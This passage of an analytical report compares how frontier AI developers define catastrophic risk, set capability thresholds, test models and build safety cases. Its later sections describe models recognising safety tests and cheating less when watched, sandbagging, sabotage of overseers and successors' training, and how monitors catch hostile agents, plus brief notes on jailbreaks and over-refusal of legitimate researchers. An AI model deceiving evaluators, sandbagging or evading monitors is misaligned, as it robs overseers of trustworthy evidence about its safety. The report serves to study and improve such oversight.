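| "Catastrophic risk" for Anthropic | No figure | No figure |

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is 200 times California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, its threshold for casualties is 40 times as high. A cyberattack that cost $30 billion and killed nobody would cause a large enough loss for California's definition and for the Forum's rough guide of tens of billions of dollars, but OpenAI would not count it as severe.

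Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without a number, as the worst harms that advanced AI could cause. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning, not in any legal sense. One of its thresholds is more concrete and covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 has caused about seven million confirmed deaths, more than 100,000 times California's figure of 50.

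Anthropic has been more willing to use numbers when proposing laws. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

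A definition in words can cover harms that are hard to express as deaths or dollars, such as the collapse of a government. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency also uses a definition in words, which includes extraordinary disruption to "national morale" and government functions. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has applied such a definition consistently.

The choice of definition makes little difference for the best-known dangers. A developer judges a whole area of risk by its worst plausible outcome, and an engineered pandemic would meet any of these definitions. The choice matters more when the worst plausible outcome might meet only some of them, such as a wave of automated fraud that costs $30 billion. California's lawmakers would call that catastrophic if it came from a single incident, but OpenAI's framework could leave it out.

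### The agreed domains

The Forum sees a consensus emerging around three domains, and every member's framework covers at least two of them.

The first risk is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The main worry is that a model could give people with few resources abilities that only a small number of well-resourced groups have had. It might supply specialist knowledge, identify new agents or improve production methods.

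Advanced cyberattacks are another domain. Developers look for models that could get past current defences in new ways, or greatly reduce the expertise needed for a sophisticated attack. An attack on several critical systems at once could interrupt essential services across a country.

The remaining domain is advanced autonomous behaviour, where the danger comes from what an AI system does on its own. A system might pursue unintended aims that emerged during training. AI systems might also automate AI research and improve so quickly that people have too little time to deal with the other risks. The Forum notes that this domain has no historical precedent and no established methods of assessment. Anthropic describes one version of the threat inside AI companies, where a model with wide access could tamper with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

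The companies agree less than these labels suggest. Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier called Research Categories, for abilities that do not meet all five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. The main reasons were that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A nuclear weapon could clearly kill thousands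 of people, so a lack of severity cannot be the reason for the move. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research. It also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons.

OpenAI tracks the risk of AI self-improvement because it considers it plausible, new and potentially irreversible. That argument is reasonable, and OpenAI can measure how much a model speeds up research. But the harm would come later, if new abilities appeared faster than people could understand or control them, so the route to thousands of casualties is much less direct than for a biological weapon.

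### From a domain to a scenario

"Cyberattack" is too broad for anyone to test. Developers narrow it down through threat modelling, a method they borrowed from cybersecurity and national security.

According to the Forum, analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it, or start with something a model does well and ask how people could misuse it. The best work does both. Once a danger looks serious enough, researchers examine it in more depth by surveying experts, forecasting when models might gain the necessary abilities, studying similar past technologies and running tabletop exercises. The result is a description of a specific attacker, the tasks that attacker must complete, and the abilities and tools each task requires.

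In one example it published, Meta wants to prevent a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practices. In the threat scenario, a model gets into the network, gains higher levels of access, moves between machines, finds sensitive data and copies it out, so that the attacker can demand a ransom or steal the company's most important intellectual property. The scenario includes only attacks that are very quick or much cheaper than buying the service on the black market.

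Meta then lists abilities the model would need. One is solving complex "capture the flag" challenges (hacking exercises with a hidden target) as reliably as a professional. Testers check for these abilities first. If the model has all of them, they examine whether it could make the whole scenario possible.

OpenAI divides the process of creating a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It tests models on each stage, including on whether they can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work. Testing by stage is more informative than a biology exam because a model that knows a lot of general biology may still be useless at the stage where a novice would get stuck.

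Threat models also have to distinguish between attackers. Meta separates states from other groups, and skilled people from unskilled ones. An attacker's skill affects what counts as dangerous help, because a novice may need instructions for making a known weapon, while an expert already has those and would gain only from something new. OpenAI also considers harm caused by a misaligned model without a human attacker, which calls for different safeguards.

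Each of Meta's scenarios describes a step that is essential to causing a disaster. Meta reasons that if a model cannot enable that step, it cannot be used to bring about the disaster. This holds only if the step really is essential. For example, Meta's experts might believe that every attacker has to break into the network from outside, and overlook a model that helps by persuading an employee to hand over a password. If the model can enable the step, other barriers to the disaster may remain. Meta's 2025 framework required the company to pause development while it looked for them.

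Outsiders have trouble checking this reasoning. Meta withholds the full list of steps and abilities because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. That caution makes sense for a document that describes how to carry out an attack, but readers must largely take Meta's word that a step is essential.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and it pointed to other protections. It already banned using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigated influence operations (organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception). It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and cited its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

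OpenAI did not say how it had judged persuasion on each test. Severity is the most obvious obstacle, because a model that swings an election kills nobody directly and the damage is hard to value in money. Persuasion could pass or fail the novelty test, since propaganda is old but no earlier tool could hold tailored conversations with millions of people at once. Speed is also debatable, because opinions usually change gradually but a country cannot easily undo an election result. Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a conversation changes someone's stated opinion, but harm to a democracy is much harder to measure.

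Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts were split on the update as a whole. Some praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or get around safeguards. Others had concerns, including Mowshowitz, who complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk but acknowledged that other AI companies had some of the same faults.

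Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This definition excludes everyday persuasion, such as advertising, and keeps the part that might meet a high bar for severity. OpenAI could have narrowed its own category in the same way, but it covers harmful manipulation only in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

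A few developers' frameworks cover a wider range of harms, including illegal discrimination (Cohere and NVIDIA) and child sexual abuse material. Both are serious, and companies need firm rules against them. But they already happen without frontier AI, and a developer can often count cases and measure whether its safeguards reduce them. Ordinary risk management suits these harms, provided the company does it well.

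### How long should the list be?

The practical argument for a short list is that each entry takes a lot of work. OpenAI has to maintain a threat model, tests and safeguards for every category it tracks, and its deeper checks can include laboratory studies and outside evaluators. Meta wants to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its efforts over many theoretical risks. OpenAI likewise promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" when it announced the 2025 changes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*.

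The Forum adds that people in different countries broadly agree about these dangers. International law already covers some of them, while views on other AI risks depend more on culture. For example, almost everyone wants to prevent a chemical attack, but people disagree about where political argument becomes manipulation. Companies can therefore adopt similar thresholds for weapons more easily than for speech. A promise to halt development is also more believable when it applies to a few well-defined abilities, since a company that had to halt development over every serious social harm would probably soon weaken the rule.

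The weakness of a short list is that a harm can be enormous without being sudden. Suppose, hypothetically, that bad financial advice from a widely used model costs each of 400 million people $500 over several years. The total is

400,000,000 × $500 = $200 billion,

which is enough to meet OpenAI's figure for severe economic damage. Yet the harm would probably fail the test for speed or irreversibility, because the losses build up slowly and the developer could correct the model along the way. It would also fall outside California's definition, which requires a single incident.

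It makes sense to treat slow harms differently because people have time to notice them and respond. But somebody has to measure the losses, and the developer needs a reason to act on them. Neither is certain when each user loses too little to complain and the company does not pay for the damage. If the ordinary policies are weak, a slow harm left to them may go unaddressed until it is very large.

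The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend. A company needs some way to know when a model has crossed a threshold, but a strict test for measurability can exclude the risks that people understand least, and a danger that is hard to measure isn't necessarily small. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address this problem. They include sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use, and undermining safeguards, where a model deceives its overseers or sabotages the controls on it. OpenAI promised to study these abilities and named possible responses, such as assuming the worst plausible score for a model that may be sandbagging, but it did not give these abilities their own High or Critical thresholds.

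Some of these abilities have since become more pressing. In August 2026, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI expanded its monitoring during training to look for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework to bring these protections together.

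## How can a company prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet?

Developers can't tell from the design of a planned AI model exactly what it will be able to do. Its abilities emerge in training, and some are discovered only when people start using it. Frontier frameworks therefore describe dangerous abilities in advance, and developers check each new model for them.

### Deciding now and paying later

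In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a protective step if a model develops a particular ability. The Frontier Model Forum considers this especially useful for risks that have not yet appeared, because it helps developers avoid both paying for safeguards too early and adding them too late. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected.

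Suppose that strong security for a model's weights would cost $200 million a year, and that the first model dangerous enough to need it is three years away. By waiting, the developer saves $600 million and can use the best security methods available by then. But it will also have a finished model, impatient customers and a rival about to release something similar, all of which will make it harder to judge fairly how much danger is too much. If the developer has already published the capability level at which it will add the security, it will find that threshold harder to change, although it can still revise its framework.

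The developer also needs enough warning. If security measures take a year to build, work has to start a year before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI therefore begins preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Its lower threshold for AI self-improvement, High, has a similar purpose. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the larger investments in safety and security that it will need at the higher threshold, Critical.

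### From a threat to a test

A threat model helps a developer find out what stops people from causing a disaster today. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic considers a team of attackers with millions of dollars and the help of people with recent PhDs from top universities. The team lacks one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model therefore crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist to take a weapon from design to deployment.

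Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a full trial would mean building it. Developers use substitute tests instead, starting with those that are easiest to run. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score at which the model may have reached the real capability threshold. Automated tests suit a company that releases new models often.

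OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall, meaning that they catch most of the dangerous models, and high precision, meaning that most of the alarms are correct. The two can conflict. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous:

| Setting of the alarm | Models flagged | Dangerous models among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 20 | 5 | 100% | 25% |
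| High score | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

The low setting is better for a quick and simple early test, because further testing can clear the 15 harmless models, but a dangerous model that the early test misses may get no further testing. OpenAI also runs deeper tests from time to time to check that the automated ones still work.

When a model triggers an indicator, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior group that reviews these results, can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, in which experts might try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, included two "uplift trials", which compare how well people do with and without the model's help. One was on a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic biology scenario. Uplift trials are much closer to the threat model than tests of the model alone,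 but they take longer and cost more.

### Bringing out everything a model can do

A model that refuses dangerous questions will score close to zero on a test of weapons knowledge, even if it has the knowledge. An attacker who gets past the refusals will have a much more capable assistant than the test suggested.

To avoid this mistake, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. The tests use the most powerful settings and the best available "scaffold", which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may also give the model extra training, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

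Testers also need to know how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic's first policy gave a figure of 1% of compute (computing power). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods can go out of date.

Even a thorough test can underestimate a model, since people keep finding better ways to use it. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it compute for longer before it answers. A model that fails a hacking test in January might pass it in June with the same weights and better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

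### The safety margin

A company can allow for such gains by setting its warning threshold below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, measured in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic also had to repeat its tests each time effective compute grew fourfold.

Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm. By the next test, its successor has four times the effective compute. The danger threshold is at six times, so the alarm sounds before any model reaches it. If Anthropic had waited for tenfold growth before testing again, a model could have passed both the alarm and the threshold between tests.

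A buffer also gives the company time to prepare, but the amount of time depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about ten months to grow sixfold, or about five months if progress is twice as fast.

All this assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, and that the developer knows how far the alarm is from the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. Instead, staff would informally estimate how further training and research might change the results, and argue that the model was still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic also changed one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize running frequent tests over improving them.

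Those were reasonable responses to the evidence, but they replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a judgement they mostly can't check. Sudden jumps in capability also remain a problem. The analysis of misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

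Many tests don't give a clear yes or no. A model may do well on written questions about a virus, for example, while nobody knows whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI used the same standard in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in its Astra model.

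The reason for acting on such weak evidence is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the harm to expect if it does and has no extra safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If safeguards cost $50 million and a dangerous model would cause an expected $5 billion in harm, the developer should add them when it sees more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. If it waited until danger was more likely than not, it would often leave out safeguards that were worth their price.

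The disadvantage is more false alarms, which get in the way of legitimate users. A vaccine researcher may find that the model refuses to discuss a virus that is safe to discuss. As models improve, developers will also be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities, so the safeguards may become permanent before anyone has shown that they are necessary.

The same reasoning is harder to follow when the required response is drastic. A company loses little by adding a filter over a 1% chance of danger. But if the framework calls for a halt to development, the company has a strong reason to look for evidence that rules out the danger.

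### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

AI research is on Anthropic's list because a model that automated it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Under Anthropic's current definition, from July 2026, a model can meet the threshold in two ways.

A model can meet it through replacement, meaning that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines competitive as within a factor of five. If those employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, AI that did their work for up to $5 billion would count.

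The threshold can also be met through acceleration, under two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe AI capabilities advancing at twice the normal rate, or expect them to. It defines "normal" using both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automated research caused much of the speed-up, rather than factors such as extra staff or computing power.

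"Twice the rate" is easy to misread. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training methods three times as efficient. Together, these give

3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute.

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute.

The answer is 81 rather than 18 because each year's growth multiplies the growth of the year before.

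This standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips. Computing power would still grow threefold, so better methods would have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). That equals three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3), so research on methods would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Anthropic similarly warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

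A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it appears only after research has sped up. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Anthropic's replacement test can also give an early warning, since it depends on what models could do, whether or not the company already uses them.

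If Anthropic crosses its threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI systems to search those logs for signs of sabotage or theft. At least one outside expert would also review its published assessment of the risks.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview shows how much judgement the threshold requires. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic concluded that the extra gains did not come from AI-accelerated research. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Early claims inside the company about large gains from using the model had not held up.

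Daily use is good evidence, and in some ways better than a benchmark, because it covers the messy parts of research that tests leave out. But outsiders cannot repeat it, and the people making the judgement work for the company that would have to act on the result.

### Tests that models outgrow

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. A version that did not refuse requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared to be "saturated", meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

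That was probably a fair reading of the test. It also shows how an early indicator can lose its purpose, because when this one was triggered, the company learned only that it needed a better indicator.

Comparing models can help a company assess the less capable ones. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning works if Mythos 5 was below the threshold and the tests cover the right abilities. It cannot help with the most capable model because there is no stronger one to compare it with. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also looked at how capabilities had changed between models and at measures from inside the company. A trend can continue after models reach the maximum score on individual tests, but someone still has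 to decide what point on the trend counts as dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, the company acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This weakens the main advantage of an if-then commitment, because the company writes down the trigger in advance but chooses how to detect it later, when it may already have a model it wants to release.

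### Thresholds that are hard to apply

Better tests would not settle what a threshold means. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition for automated AI research:

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: a model dramatically speeds up effective scaling |
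| February 2026 | A model fits two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| July 2026 | Models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic made another revision in April 2026. The July version covers a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI does much of the research but overall progress is no faster than before. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year with AI's help and would have grown only threefold without it. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been. Anthropic would not count this, because progress might continue at the same rate if other factors kept slowing it down. Anthropic intends the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

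The definition fits that purpose, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI systems covers part of that danger, because it applies to systems with wide access inside an AI company.

The old lower level would have given an earlier warning. As GovAI explain, Anthropic had promised to produce an "affirmative case" if a model reached that level, showing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February rewrite removed both the lower level and the promise. Anthropic now writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards.

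An unclear threshold is a bigger problem when the company would lose a lot by crossing it. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. Reaching a higher threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. When the evidence is ambiguous, even honest staff are likely to be more convinced by the answer that lets the company's work continue.

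In response, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger even if no model has crossed a threshold. It also puts less emphasis on a yes-or-no judgment for each threshold, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview. This lets the company admit a growing risk without setting off a drastic response, but also makes it less clear what level of risk would make the company act.

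### Models that suspect a test

A safety test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more commonly distinguishing tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Chinese models can recognise tests too. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for test awareness in a study by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026).

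A score for test awareness does not by itself show that a model's other test results are wrong, because it does not show whether suspecting a test changes what the model does. A model that suspected a test all the time, even in real use, might behave the same way throughout.

Anthropic has tried to use signals inside the model to measure how far awareness of being tested shapes its behaviour. An investigator studies each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores how far that awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports high scores in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more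 dangerous than it is.

Two experiments give more direct evidence, but they suggest different conclusions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and used an artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a model look much more honest in a test than in real use.

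*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

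Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and true and false descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test also had the biggest gaps between tests and real use. This suggests that a developer should find out what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it has noticed the test.

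Both experiments concern how models behave, whereas most capability thresholds depend on what models can do. Test awareness would distort a capability evaluation if it led to sandbagging, which means performing poorly on purpose. Neither experiment shows this, but a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test might also hold back its abilities. A developer therefore cannot assume that test awareness leaves capability results unaffected.

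OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, and its framework suggests looking for testing methods that overcome sandbagging. Developers also commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning while it works, which could catch behaviour that a test missed. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests that indicate several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

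Another limitation Anthropic lists in its August analysis is that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It also recommends that once AI can automate research, developers across the industry carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. By then, AI may be doing much of the risk analysis.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

An if-then commitment can only help with a danger that somebody has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum includes most of the leading companies, but it reports only that "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks. These developers study how people use their models after release, or consult experts from fields the framework does not yet cover.

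A company that studies how people use its model after release may still discover a sudden danger too late, because the people who could cause it already have the model. Experts can raise concerns earlier, but the company has to know which fields to ask about.

One of OpenAI's Research Categories is long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction to achieve something like a major cyberattack. OpenAI may respond to this risk by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. A poorly understood risk can therefore affect a model's release before OpenAI has set a threshold for that risk.

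Anthropic's experience shows why these lists need regular revision. Its first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, partly as a placeholder while the company learned more about the threats. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for its stricter safeguards and would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation. In March 2025, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards. Its Risk Reports must now also explain how it chooses which threats to assess.

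These reviews make it easier to correct a list, but they do not ensure that anyone looks for what it leaves out. Both companies' frameworks describe tests for known dangers in much more detail than the search for new ones.

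## Who decides that a dangerous model is safe enough, and on what evidence?

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to decide whether the model meets the residual-risk threshold before releasing it or training it further. American aviation has a numerical limit on catastrophic failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic express their standards in words. Their own executives decide whether a model meets those standards.

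### The wording of the test

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated High must meet this standard before release, and one rated Critical must also meet it during development. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model meets the standard by considering the model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work and the risk that other companies' models already pose.

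AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right aim at any level of danger. Two members of the group could agree that the safeguards leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe attack each year but disagree about whether that is sufficient, and the framework gives them no way to settle it. OpenAI is more exact about individual safeguards, since staff choose how to measure each one and what score it must reach. But a safeguard can reach its score without anyone having decided how much risk is acceptable overall.

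The standard for Critical models was even less complete. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and two weeks later it classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for Astra in the same announcement, so it was setting the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it.

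Anthropic used to list the controls that each level of danger would require. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low. In its Risk Reports, it analyses the absolute risk from each threat, meaning all the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

OpenAI does not include benefits among the factors it lists for its Safety Advisory Group. On paper, a model's value to vaccine research could therefore make up for a weak safeguard at Anthropic, but not at OpenAI. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but Anthropic, unlike them, earns money from the products it approves, which gives it a reason to overrate their benefits.

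Meta's 2025 framework attached a consequence to each of three risk ratings. A model was rated high if it gave significant help towards one of Meta's threat scenarios, and Meta would withhold it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario, the rating was critical and Meta would stop development. These rules set out the consequences more clearly than OpenAI's wording does, though staff still have to judge what counts as "significant" help.

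Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied more on the people making the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes the framework's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, a governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan. The rule doesn't specify how much risk that body may accept.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers need different safeguards against people who misuse a model, thieves who copy its weights, and unauthorised acts by the model itself.

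OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about misuse. Staff can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse before it causes too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. They must cover each plausible route to severe harm with at least one of these claims.

The evidence comes largely from people trying to defeat the safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give answers it should refuse, and record how much time and money each success took. OpenAI also suggests measuring how often jailbreaks appear in real use, how quickly staff fix a new one, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

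OpenAI used to rerun its capability evaluations on a model with the safeguards switched on. It dropped this approach in April 2025 as flawed. A model might refuse every question in such a test and still answer an attacker who worded a question differently.

### Safeguards against theft

To protect model weights, OpenAI encrypts them, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It checks these controls through outside audits and by having specialists try to break in.

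A security test provides evidence only about the kinds of thief it covers. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard for models at the first weapons threshold did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. That may be right, but it means Anthropic could meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal the weights.

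Anthropic recommends much stronger protection once AI can automate research. It thinks developers should then be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and should have controls that even the chief executive cannot get around.

### Safeguards against the model's own acts

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause severe harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions and human values, that monitors would stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need. The first argument is the simplest, but it becomes harder to make as models improve.

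Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model recognises the test. OpenAI therefore suggests testing the monitors separately. Testers can train a deliberately hostile AI agent, or pretend to be one, and count how many harmful actions the monitors detect. If the monitors catch 196 of 200 forms of sabotage, their recall against those attacks is 98%. The result holds whether or not the real model is hostile, provided the testers have thought of the methods a hostile model would use.

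OpenAI described one such monitoring system in August 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The system alerts staff to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

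The right safeguards also depend on a model's stage of development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated computing environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model; and protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release. A developer that assessed its safeguards only at release would miss the danger of a model breaking out of its research environment.

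### Bringing the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case connects these separate test results to a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The setting matters because an argument for letting 50 vetted scientists use a model may not justify giving it to the public.

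Suppose a developer wants to release a model that has crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Its main claim is that the release will not significantly increase the chance of a novice making such a weapon. A short, hypothetical safety case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get dangerous help from the public version | Specialists attack the filters for 3,000 hours and find one jailbreak, which staff fix | Outside attackers have more time and share their methods |
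| Monitors catch anyone who gets past the filters before they learn enough to build a weapon | Testers play 200 attackers, and the monitors flag 190 within a day | A real attacker may spread requests over many accounts |
| Only vetted scientists can use the version without filters | Testers apply 60 times under false identities and fail every time | A vetted scientist may have bad intentions |
| Nobody outside the company can obtain the weights | Hired attackers try to reach them for a month and fail | A state could spend far more |

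The format lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. For example, the reviewer might notice that the case does not cover an attacker who takes over a real scientist's account. The reviewer can also ask whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. By the rule of three, 60 failed applications leave an upper limit of

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

for the chance that a false application succeeds. If 400 impostors applied, as many as 20 might get in. After 600 failed test applications, the limit would be 0.5%, or about 2 of the 400. The developer can then decide whether to run more tests or remove the unfiltered version.

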